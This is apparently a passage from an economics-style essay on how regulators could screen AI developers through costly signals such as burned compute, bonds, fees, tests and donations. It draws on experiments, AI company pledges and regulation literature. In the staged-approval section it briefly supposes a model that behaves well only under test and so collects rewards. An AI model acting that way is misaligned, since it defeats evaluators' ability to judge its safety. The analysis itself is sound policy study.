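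Sacrifices can also win more trust than they deserve. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) ran an experiment on promises that took different amounts of effort to send. Recipients trusted more often after promises that took more effort, but the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy, and recipients did not expect them to be when asked. A regulator that responded in the same way might approve a developer because it burned compute, even though an unsafe rival with spare chips could have done so just as easily.

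### Threats that cost something

Most other experiments come from the study of international conflict, where a state may pay a cost to show it is willing to fight. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, randomly assigned some senders a stronger willingness to fight. Those senders were more likely to pay a sunk cost, as theory predicts, but receivers did not back down in the way senders expected.

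*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) gives more detail on these results. Receivers were equally likely to back down whether or not the sender had paid, so a sender that knew this would not have paid. The payment was 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, which in theory was enough to separate the two types of sender completely. Even threats that cost nothing deterred 51% of receivers online and 56% in a laboratory.

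The payment may have been too small to impress anyone. In December 2017, Quek tested larger ones on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the threat had cost Country X 0, 2 or 10 on the same scale, where 10 meant "extremely costly". They rated how likely Country X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Each person saw one kind of cost and one amount.

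| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already paid and gone for good | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Payable only if X does not carry out the threat | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Payable in instalments, whatever X does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Already paid, but X recovers it by carrying out the threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

The sunk costs in the first row are the closest match to burning compute. A high sunk cost clearly raised the rating, by 0.85. A low one did not raise it, and the apparent fall from 3.42 to 2.99 could be chance. Quek suggests that people may read a half-hearted signal as a sign of weak resolve. The 100,000-chip burn would cost a leading developer only about 5% of a month's revenue, so a regulator might well put it nearer to 2 than to 10.

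Ratings in the left-hand column range from 3.11 to 4.45, although all four descriptions there involve a threat that costs nothing and should be rated about the same. That difference is bigger than the one produced by the largest sunk cost. People were apparently responding to the wording as well as to the cost, which makes comparisons between rows less reliable than comparisons within a row.

The participants were also members of the public, and officials might be more sceptical. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon put similar questions to members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*. Sunk costs and public commitments affected how resolved a leader seemed to both politicians and the public.

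Respondents in surveys like these give an opinion about an imaginary country. In Quek's earlier experiments, people had to decide whether to back down, with real rewards at stake, and the sunk cost made no difference. A regulator's task is more like the one in Quek's experiments. The receivers in Amsterdam also played for money and did respond to burning, but they had dozens of rounds to learn what a burn meant. A regulator deciding on a few major models a year would learn much more slowly. Threats also differ from safety claims, because spending money on a threat shows determination, and a developer can be determined to release an unsafe model.

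### Restaurants that pay for attention

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?* (Sahni and Nair, 2016), which tested Nelson's idea about advertising. The experiment, run with the restaurant search service Zomato, covered about 200,000 users in 13 Asian cities and more than 600 restaurants that had chosen to advertise. Some users saw a restaurant's listing labeled as an advertisement, while others saw the same listing in the same position without the label.

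Users who saw a label saying that the restaurant had paid for its listing called the restaurant 77% more often. The label contained no facts about the food. Showing the listing mainly brought people to the restaurant's page, while the label mainly made those who visited the page more likely to call. This suggests that the label worked by telling users about the payment, not by drawing attention to the listing.

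Other findings fit the theory. The label helped most when users knew least about a restaurant, such as when it had few ratings. It also shifted users towards restaurants with better ratings. The later version of the study, *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?* (Sahni and Nair, 2020), adds that restaurants that advertised during the experiment had higher ratings two years later. Users who treated an advertisement as a good sign therefore seem to have been right on average.

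Sahni and Nair counted calls but could not observe spending. The true effect of the signal may be larger than 77%, because some users probably trust an unpaid listing more, assuming it matches their search better. The experiment also cannot show how trust depends on the size of the sacrifice, since the label did not reveal how much the restaurant had paid.

Restaurant customers can learn from many meals whether restaurants that advertise are any good. If unsafe models cause rare but very serious accidents, a regulator may have to decide how to interpret a compute burn long before it has comparable evidence.

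### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

AI developers' sacrifices have not been pure money burning, because each developer kept or hoped to gain something of value, such as research results, a better product or a better reputation. This makes it hard to tell how much each developer lost overall.

OpenAI's pledge is the closest in subject because it concerned compute. In July 2023 the company set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received close to that share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips.

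The promise was also very hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% in each, or even 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the final year. If it meant the last of these, nobody could have shown in 2024 that OpenAI had broken the promise.

The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", so OpenAI could have kept it in full while giving the work a shrinking share of its compute as capacity grew. If OpenAI's capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year, the rate Emberson estimates for the world as a whole, 20% of its 2023 capacity would have been 6% of its total a year later and 0.6% after three years.

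Outsiders learned about the shortfall from employees, and would probably learn about a faked burn the same way. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's other sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. A later investigation by the *New Yorker* put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

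Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would not have burned the compute, because a company that sells AI systems benefits from knowing how to control them, and an ambitious research programme helps it recruit.

In a 2024 letter, Senator Schatz's office asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate the promised 20% of its computing resources to safety research, or what percentage it was dedicating instead. OpenAI told lawmakers it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*. Its reply referred to safety-related research in general, which is much broader than the Superalignment team's work. Warren and Trahan (2024) then wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a "discrepancy" between his public comments and reports of the company's actions, and asked about its protections for whistleblowers.

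These officials did not take the promise as proof of good faith. But they were responding to reports that OpenAI had broken it, so their letters do not show how they would have judged a sacrifice the company had actually made.

### Models that developers held back

A developer that delays a model gives up sales, and everyone can see that the model is not on the market. Anthropic delayed the release of its chatbot Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT came out first. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cites the delay as an example of a company going beyond public statements to signal that it will develop AI responsibly. Its other example is the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4, which describes the model's risks and tests.

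Anthropic probably lost early customers and publicity by waiting to release Claude, so the delay was a more expensive signal than publishing a document. But outsiders could not tell how close Claude was to being ready for release or how many customers it would have drawn. The company also gained time to improve the product and a reputation for restraint that could help it later. CSET itself warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Its analysts also did not have to decide whether to approve a model based on the delay.

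In February 2026, Anthropic weakened a commitment to hold back models that could be dangerous. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* (2026), the company would now delay such a model only while it believed it had a significant lead over its rivals. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026) attributes the change to competition and the lack of federal regulation. Anthropic also published a new safety roadmap and said it remained committed to high standards.

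The change makes the commitment less useful as a signal, because it now applies only when a developer has a large lead and can wait a few months without losing many customers. It lapses when rivals are close behind and the developer may lose a great deal by waiting. Even the old commitment required no sacrifice until a dangerous model existed, and nobody could force Anthropic to keep it.

Critics disagree about what the change reveals. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, calls the company's earlier stance a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. TechTrenches' commentary *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* discusses the change alongside the company's rising valuation but concedes that outsiders can see the dates but not the motives. A company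 that sincerely meant to keep its promise and then decided it was giving up too much would have behaved the same way as one that never meant to keep it.

Soon afterwards, on 7 April, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public, because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic gave selected technology companies access so that they could strengthen their defences first. Those companies could test whether the model was as capable as Anthropic said, which outsiders could not do with the first Claude. It is less clear how much Anthropic lost. It gave up sales to the general public, but a long document about its most capable model is also good publicity.

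### A weaker model and a lost customer

A developer could also give up some of a model's abilities. Suppose removing material about cyberattacks from the training data lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. If the previous model scored 30%, the developer has given up a sixth of the improvement it could have had on that test.

Anyone with access to the model can test the score of 80%, but outsiders can check the 90% only if the developer also trained a version with the material and lets them test it. The developer's motive would also be unclear, because a model with weaker hacking skills is worth less to security companies but may spare its developer trouble if criminals misuse it.

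Unlike burning compute, leaving material out of training changes the model. A regulator worried about cyberattacks benefits if the model is less able to help with them, even if the regulator learns nothing about the developer's intentions. The benefit may not last if the developer publishes the weights, because other people can then train the model further on the missing material.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department shows how a loss can bring in business. *Anthropic Has a Strong Legal Case Against Trump's DoD* (Drew, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and cut off commercial ties with it. The loss was easy to verify because the government had imposed it. But the standoff also won Anthropic admirers and helped drive a surge in use that briefly took Claude to the top of the US App Store, according to Axios. Counting only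 the lost contracts would therefore overestimate what the dispute cost the company.

The same could happen with burned compute. If idling chips for a month attracted enough customers who cared about safety, the new business would offset part of the loss. An unsafe developer would benefit too, until customers found out about its model. Suppose the publicity is worth 0.2 to every developer that burns. In the case where approval is worth 0.7 to an unsafe developer, the burn would then have to be 0.9 to deter it. A regulator that still asked for 0.7 would be approving unsafe models.

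### What officials have asked for

In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Casar (2026) called the company's reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs. He still considered the reply informative because it revealed serious security errors by OpenAI and the makers of software it relied on.

Records are useful for questions about what has already happened. The Federal Trade Commission investigates unfair and deceptive practices, so it needs to know what a company knew, what it did and what it told its customers, and it can subpoena documents and testimony to find out. A burn of any size would not establish any of this. A regulator deciding whether to approve a new model might ask for different evidence, particularly if the developer's records did not settle whether the model was safe.

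Casar's request also does not show what Casar thought of the sacrifices developers had already made. An official who does not mention a delay may have found it convincing, unconvincing or irrelevant.

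## Penalties, tests and donations compared with burning

In the base case, a safe developer must burn its whole gain from approval, because burning costs an unsafe developer no more than it costs a safe one. A regulator could learn as much at far lower cost if the expense fell mainly on developers who made false claims.

CSET sorts costly signals into four kinds, the same four that Quek put to American adults. They differ in when the sender pays and in whether its later conduct changes the bill:

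| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Who bears it | CSET's example from AI | Equivalent for a developer seeking approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | Every sender | Building facilities to test models | Burning compute |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Every sender | Accounting for the use of chips in data centres | Paying for years of inspections |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Senders that break their word | Publicly committing to test models | A fine for a false claim |
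| Reducible | At once, with a possible refund | Mainly senders that break their word | Investing in models that are easier to interpret | A deposit that it gets back if the model proves safe |

Sunk and instalment costs can separate safe developers from unsafe ones only if the two differ in how much they value approval or in how much they lose by sending the signal. Tied hands and reducible costs can separate them even if they are alike in both respects, as long as the regulator has some chance of finding out later who was telling the truth.

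### A bond in the base case

Suppose the regulator approves any developer that deposits a bond of *D*, and the developer loses the bond if the regulator finds the model unsafe within a set period. The regulator catches an unsafe model with probability 0.4 and wrongly finds a safe one unsafe with probability 0.02. An unsafe developer that deposits the bond gains 1 − 0.4*D* on average, so a bond of at least 2.5 deters it. A safe developer that deposits 2.5 loses 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.05 on average and keeps 0.95, whereas it would keep nothing if it had to burn compute instead.

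The safe developer's average loss is the probability of wrongly blaming a safe model divided by the probability of catching an unsafe one:

| Chance of catching an unsafe model | Chance of blaming a safe model | Bond needed | Safe developer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 50 | 1 |

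When the two probabilities are equal, the bond costs a safe developer as much as burning does. A regulator that cannot tell safe models from unsafe ones even after release therefore gains nothing by asking for a bond instead.

A bond can distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones in cases where burning compute can't. For example, if approval is worth 1.2 to an unsafe developer and 1 to a safe one, no amount of burning separates them, but a bond of 3 does, and it costs the safe developer 0.06 on average. A cash bond also avoids most of the deep-pockets objection, because having spare chips doesn't make it cheaper.

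Tying up the money also has a cost. Suppose the bond runs for two years and earns 6 percentage points a year less than the developer could have earned elsewhere. Every developer then loses 12% of the bond whatever happens, which is an instalment cost. This loss helps deter unsafe developers, so the bond can be smaller, at 1.92. A safe developer loses 0.27 on average and keeps 0.73.

A bond also helps when developers are unsure about their own models. With the private test that 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass, a bond of 2.75 deters developers whose models failed and leaves those whose models passed with 0.56 on average. Of the models that passed, 37% are still unsafe, the same share as with a burn. But unlike a burn, a bond gives developers a reason to test again for faults and to keep safeguards in place after release, because they could still lose the bond.

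### When a bond is too small or too late

A developer cannot pay a penalty larger than its assets. If a start-up with assets of 1 faces a fine of 2.5, its expected loss is only 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Approval is worth 1, so the start-up will apply even if its model is unsafe. Collecting the fine in advance solves this, but it also shuts out safe start-ups that cannot raise 2.5.

The required bond grows with the potential harm. A regulator that loses nine times as much from an unsafe approval as it gains from a safe one wants to approve only models that are at least 90% likely to be safe. To keep less confident developers away, the bond must be large enough that a developer who is 90% sure only breaks even. That developer has a 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 5.8% chance of losing the bond, so the bond must be 1/0.058, or about 17 times the value of approval. For an approval worth $5 billion, that is $86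 billion. Even this would not cover the damage from a catastrophe, so the public would bear the rest.

The regulator may also catch an unsafe model only after returning the bond. If this happens with three quarters of the unsafe models it eventually catches, the chance of catching one in time is 0.1, and the bond has to be 10. Patell and Guest describe the same weakness in escrow, where an independent third party holds assets for two sides. A state that knows when it will get its assets back can wait until then to break its promise.

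They suggest compute as a solution. A state could house many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction it does not control and keep using them remotely. The chips could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the state broke its word.

For an AI developer, pledging chips in this way would be much cheaper than burning them. If approval is worth $5 billion and a chip about $53,000, as before, burning the full value of approval would mean crushing about 94,000 chips. A bond of 2.5 times that value would mean pledging about 236,000 chips, but a safe developer would keep using them and lose fewer than 5,000 on average. The collateral would lose value as newer chips came out, so the developer would have to keep adding to it.

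### Gains that outgrow the collateral

Patell and Guest also model promises about what a state will do once it has its decisive advantage. Under tied hands, the state loses *m* only if it exploits the advantage. Under reducible costs, it gives up *m* at the start and gets it back if it shows restraint. In both cases, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if *m* is at least V_D, its gain from breaking the promise.

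If the penalty is that large, restrained and aggressive states both make the promise and keep it. The other state learns nothing about which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know. The bond in the base case works differently, by keeping unsafe developers from applying. A developer can promise not to remove its safeguards later, but a promise can't make a model it has already built safe. If removing the safeguards would save it 0.5 and the regulator would notice 40% of the time, a penalty of 1.25 is enough.

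The power shift problem arises here too, because V_D may come to exceed any collateral that seemed large at the start. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the amount in escrow as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. An aggressive state might also take its assets back by force. Destroying the assets at the first sign of a breach would make this harder, since the state would have to attack its adversary and the escrow holder at once. A company is more likely to use lawyers and lobbyists to recover its bond, and a government that depends on the company's models may return it with little resistance.

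### Tests that also deter

An expensive test gives the regulator information about the model and can also discourage developers that expect to fail. Drug approval is the best-studied example. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) imagine a $10 million trial that leads to approval for 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval brings $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average, so it runs the trial. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

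The trial is equally accurate in both cases, but it deters only in the first. The general condition is that the average reward for a bad product must be no more than the cost of the trial. For a simple pass-or-fail test, the share of bad products that pass can be at most

cost of the test / value of approval.

So the more an approval is worth, the stricter the test has to be. Bates and colleagues apply this to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, assuming that trials cost $50 million in total. Requiring two successful trials deters a company with a placebo even if approval would bring $10 billion, but not if it would bring $100 billion. If one success in two trials were enough, the company's expected profit on a $10 billion approval would be $444 million.

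They also prove that a regulator that has no idea how many applicants are bad, and wants the best worst-case outcome, should always meet this condition. Otherwise, enough bad applicants could leave it worse off than approving nothing.

Tests of AI models may be too cheap to deter developers of unsafe models. If a test costs $10 million and approval is worth $5 billion, taking the test is worthwhile for these developers when it passes more than 0.2% of unsafe models. The regulator could add a fee to deter them. In the base case, a fee of 0.05 would be enough for a test that passes 80% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones.

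Burned compute could more realistically serve as an entry fee for a test. The $216 million burn from the earlier examples is far too small to work by itself when approval is worth $5 billion, but as an entry fee it would deter unsafe developers from taking any test that passed no more than 4.3% of their models. A cash fee would have the same effect without wasting compute.

The developer has to pay the fee for every attempt and must not be able to rehearse the test. A drug company cannot cheaply run the official trial in private first, but an AI developer that knew the questions could adjust its model until it passed, and would pay the fee only once it was confident of passing. If rehearsal raised an unsafe model's chance of passing to 50%, the fee would have to rise to 0.5.

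Setting the pass mark also involves a compromise between wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), the regulator tries to minimise a combination of the two while applicants decide whether to take part. In the base case, with a fee of 0.05, no unsafe developer applies if the test passes 5% of unsafe models. If it passes 6%, all of them apply, and about 15% of approved models are unsafe.

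### Staged approval

Evidence about an AI model accumulates after release, so a regulator may want to approve it in stages. But this tempts a developer to keep testing until it gets a lucky result and then stop. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to reward good results along the way without attracting bad applicants.

Their method uses a running score of the evidence that starts at 1. If the product is bad, the score averages at most 1 no matter when the applicant chooses to stop, and the chance that it ever reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*. The regulator sets certain levels and promises a reward the first time the score reaches each one. Applicants with bad products stay away if the rewards, each divided by its level, add up to no more than the entry cost.

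With an entry fee of 0.05, for example, the regulator could allow a limited release worth 0.25 when the score reached 10, and a full release worth another 0.75 when it reached 30. Since 0.25/10 + 0.75/30 = 0.05, an unsafe developer would gain nothing on average, whenever it chose to exit. This guarantee depends on knowing how unsafe models score, and it would fail if a model behaved well only under test, because the developer would then collect both rewards.

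### What costly applications do not screen out

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a firm that knows more than the regulator about its product but is not certain of its quality. The firm can run public experiments, paying for each one, before it submits or abandons the product. The experiments serve as burned money and also produce evidence.

Spending on tests often follows the opposite pattern from ordinary burning. Firms with the best private information and good early results submit soonest and so spend least, while firms with weaker products pay for more experiments in the hope of improving their record. A regulator that took heavy spending on tests as a sign of quality would therefore often favor the weaker products.

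Carpenter and Ting find that the regulator can deter the worst products but not those just below its standard. A higher cost of submission makes a submission more credible, so the regulator approves more often and approves more bad products.

Their model predicts that, after little experimentation, bad approvals are more common for firms with low testing costs, which tend to be large. After long experimentation, they are more common for smaller firms. Data on about 25 years of US drug approvals consistently supported the less intuitive prediction that, in certain conditions, larger firms' approvals contain fewer errors. The data are observational, and AI developers differ from drug companies in many ways, but the findings suggest that a regulator should consider each applicant's testing costs.

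### Records and audits

If a developer has evidence of safety that it cannot forge, it does not need to sacrifice anything. Safe developers show their evidence, and the regulator concludes that developers that show none are unsafe. In the base case, this gives the developer and the regulator 0.3 each on average, the same as under full disclosure.

This works only if the regulator can check that the evidence is complete and knows that safe developers have it. Suppose 40% of safe developers don't have it. Then about 15% of the developers that stay silent are safe, so the regulator refuses them all and approves only 18% of models instead of 30%.

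Selective reporting is a bigger danger. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a test and the developer runs five independent versions, the chance of at least one pass is 67%. The regulator therefore needs to know about every test the developer ran, so the developer would have to register tests in advance or give an auditor access to its records.

Even audits that cannot rule out serious deception can make other methods cheaper. If an audit raised the chance of catching an unsafe model from 0.4 to 0.8, the bond in the base case would fall from 2.5 to 1.25 and a safe developer's average loss from 0.05 to 0.025. Audits also have a drawback, because being open enough to send a signal can conflict with protecting privacy and security, as CSET notes.

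### Giving the compute away

The developer can also avoid the waste by giving its compute to public safety research. The table compares this donation with the other arrangements in the base case. It leaves out the cost of running tests and audits, and assumes that forfeited bonds and fees go to the public.

| Arrangement | Developer's average payoff | Regulator's average payoff | Average value passed to others |
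|---|---|---|---|
| Burn of 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Donation of 1 | 0 | 0.3 | up to 0.3 |
| Bond of 2.5 | 0.285 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| Test with a fee of 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.24 | 0.015 |
| Complete, verifiable records | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The donation passes on the full 0.3 only if the recipients value the compute as highly as the developer did. University researchers might struggle to use 100,000 chips at a month's notice. Even if they got only 40% of the value of a $216 million donation, it would do $86 million worth of good, while burning the compute would do none.

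A gift may also benefit the giver, as OpenAI's promised fifth of its compute would have, and grateful researchers may become less critical of the giver. If every developer got back 30% of what it gave, the regulator could ask for a larger donation. A donation of 1 would then leave the developer 0.7 worse off, which is enough to separate safe and unsafe developers when approval is worth 0.7 to an unsafe one.

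Unequal returns are harder to deal with. An unsafe developer may have more to gain from winning over its critics. If it gets back half of what it gives and a safe developer gets back a fifth, the unsafe developer loses 0.5 units for each unit of compute donated and the safe one loses 0.8. The unsafe developer's loss is 63% of the safe one's, below the 70% that separation requires in this case. Burning gives a clearer signal here because nobody receives anything. The regulator could get close to this by having an independent body distribute the compute and giving the developer no say in the recipients or topics.

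### When waste has a purpose

Burning money avoids the risk that a payment will corrupt whoever receives it. Suppose the regulator keeps a fee of 0.7 that a developer pays only on approval. Approving a model that is safe with probability *p* is then worth 2*p* − 1 + 0.7 to the regulator, so it will approve any model that is at least 15% likely to be safe. If the regulator keeps forfeited bonds, it gains 2.5 each time it blames a safe developer.

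W. Bentley MacLeod made a similar argument about employers in 2003. If nobody can check an employer's judgement of a worker, the employer will be tempted to call good work bad to save the bonus. *On The (Relative) Merits of Money Burning For Optimal Contracting* (Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort, 2026) summarises the solution, in which the employer pays out the same amount whatever its verdict, but some of that money is destroyed instead of going to the worker when performance is at its worst. For a regulator, sending the money to a body with no say in the verdict should work as well, unless that body can put pressure on the regulator.

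Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort find that burning is rarely the best answer. In their model, a buyer privately learns something about a seller's costs. Burning could give the buyer the ideal quantity at the lowest possible price, but adjusting the quantity to fit what the buyer has learned keeps both sides honest and costs less. Burning becomes attractive when the quantity must be fixed before the information arrives. A regulator can similarly limit how widely a developer releases its AI model and adjust the limit later. Once the developer has published the weights, the regulator can no longer do this, and the situation is closer to the one where burning helps.

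Economists have also studied regulators and employers that cannot use payments freely and must leave a decision to someone who is better informed but biased. *The Theory Of Optimal Delegation With An Application To Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2011) gives conditions under which the best policy is to let the informed party choose anything within a range, as tariff caps in trade agreements do. Burning is optimal in some other cases, and *Money burning in the theory of delegation* (Amador and Bagwell, 2020) gives sufficient conditions for it.

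In the earlier case where safety comes in degrees, the developer wants a rating 0.1 above its true level of safety. Suppose the regulator caps ratings at 0.9 and lets the developer choose its own. Developers below 0.8 then overstate their safety by 0.1, and all the others choose 0.9. The average payoffs are −0.003 for the developer and −0.009 for the regulator, both much better than with the two grades that are possible using words alone. If developers instead burn enough compute to reveal their safety fully, the regulator gets 0 but the developer averages −0.11. Burning therefore beats the cap only if the regulator's errors count more than about 12 times as much as the developer's losses.

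Burning therefore makes more sense when mistakes matter far more to the regulator than to the developer. Ambrus and Egorov (2017) similarly conclude in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* that burning is more likely when the person delegating is more sensitive to the choice than the person deciding. It is also more likely when the law sets a minimum wage. An employer that has to pay a high one may offset the extra pay by imposing pointless tasks, which waste effort and leave the worker no better off. Similarly, an agency that cannot legally charge fees or hold deposits might demand burned compute instead, though letting it charge a fee would usually be better.

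Unlike a cash bond or a donation, burning compute slows AI development, which some people would welcome. But when a burn separates safe developers from unsafe ones, only the safe ones burn compute. The unsafe ones fail to win approval and keep all their chips for the next model. A regulator that wanted slower development would do better to limit the compute every developer may use for training.
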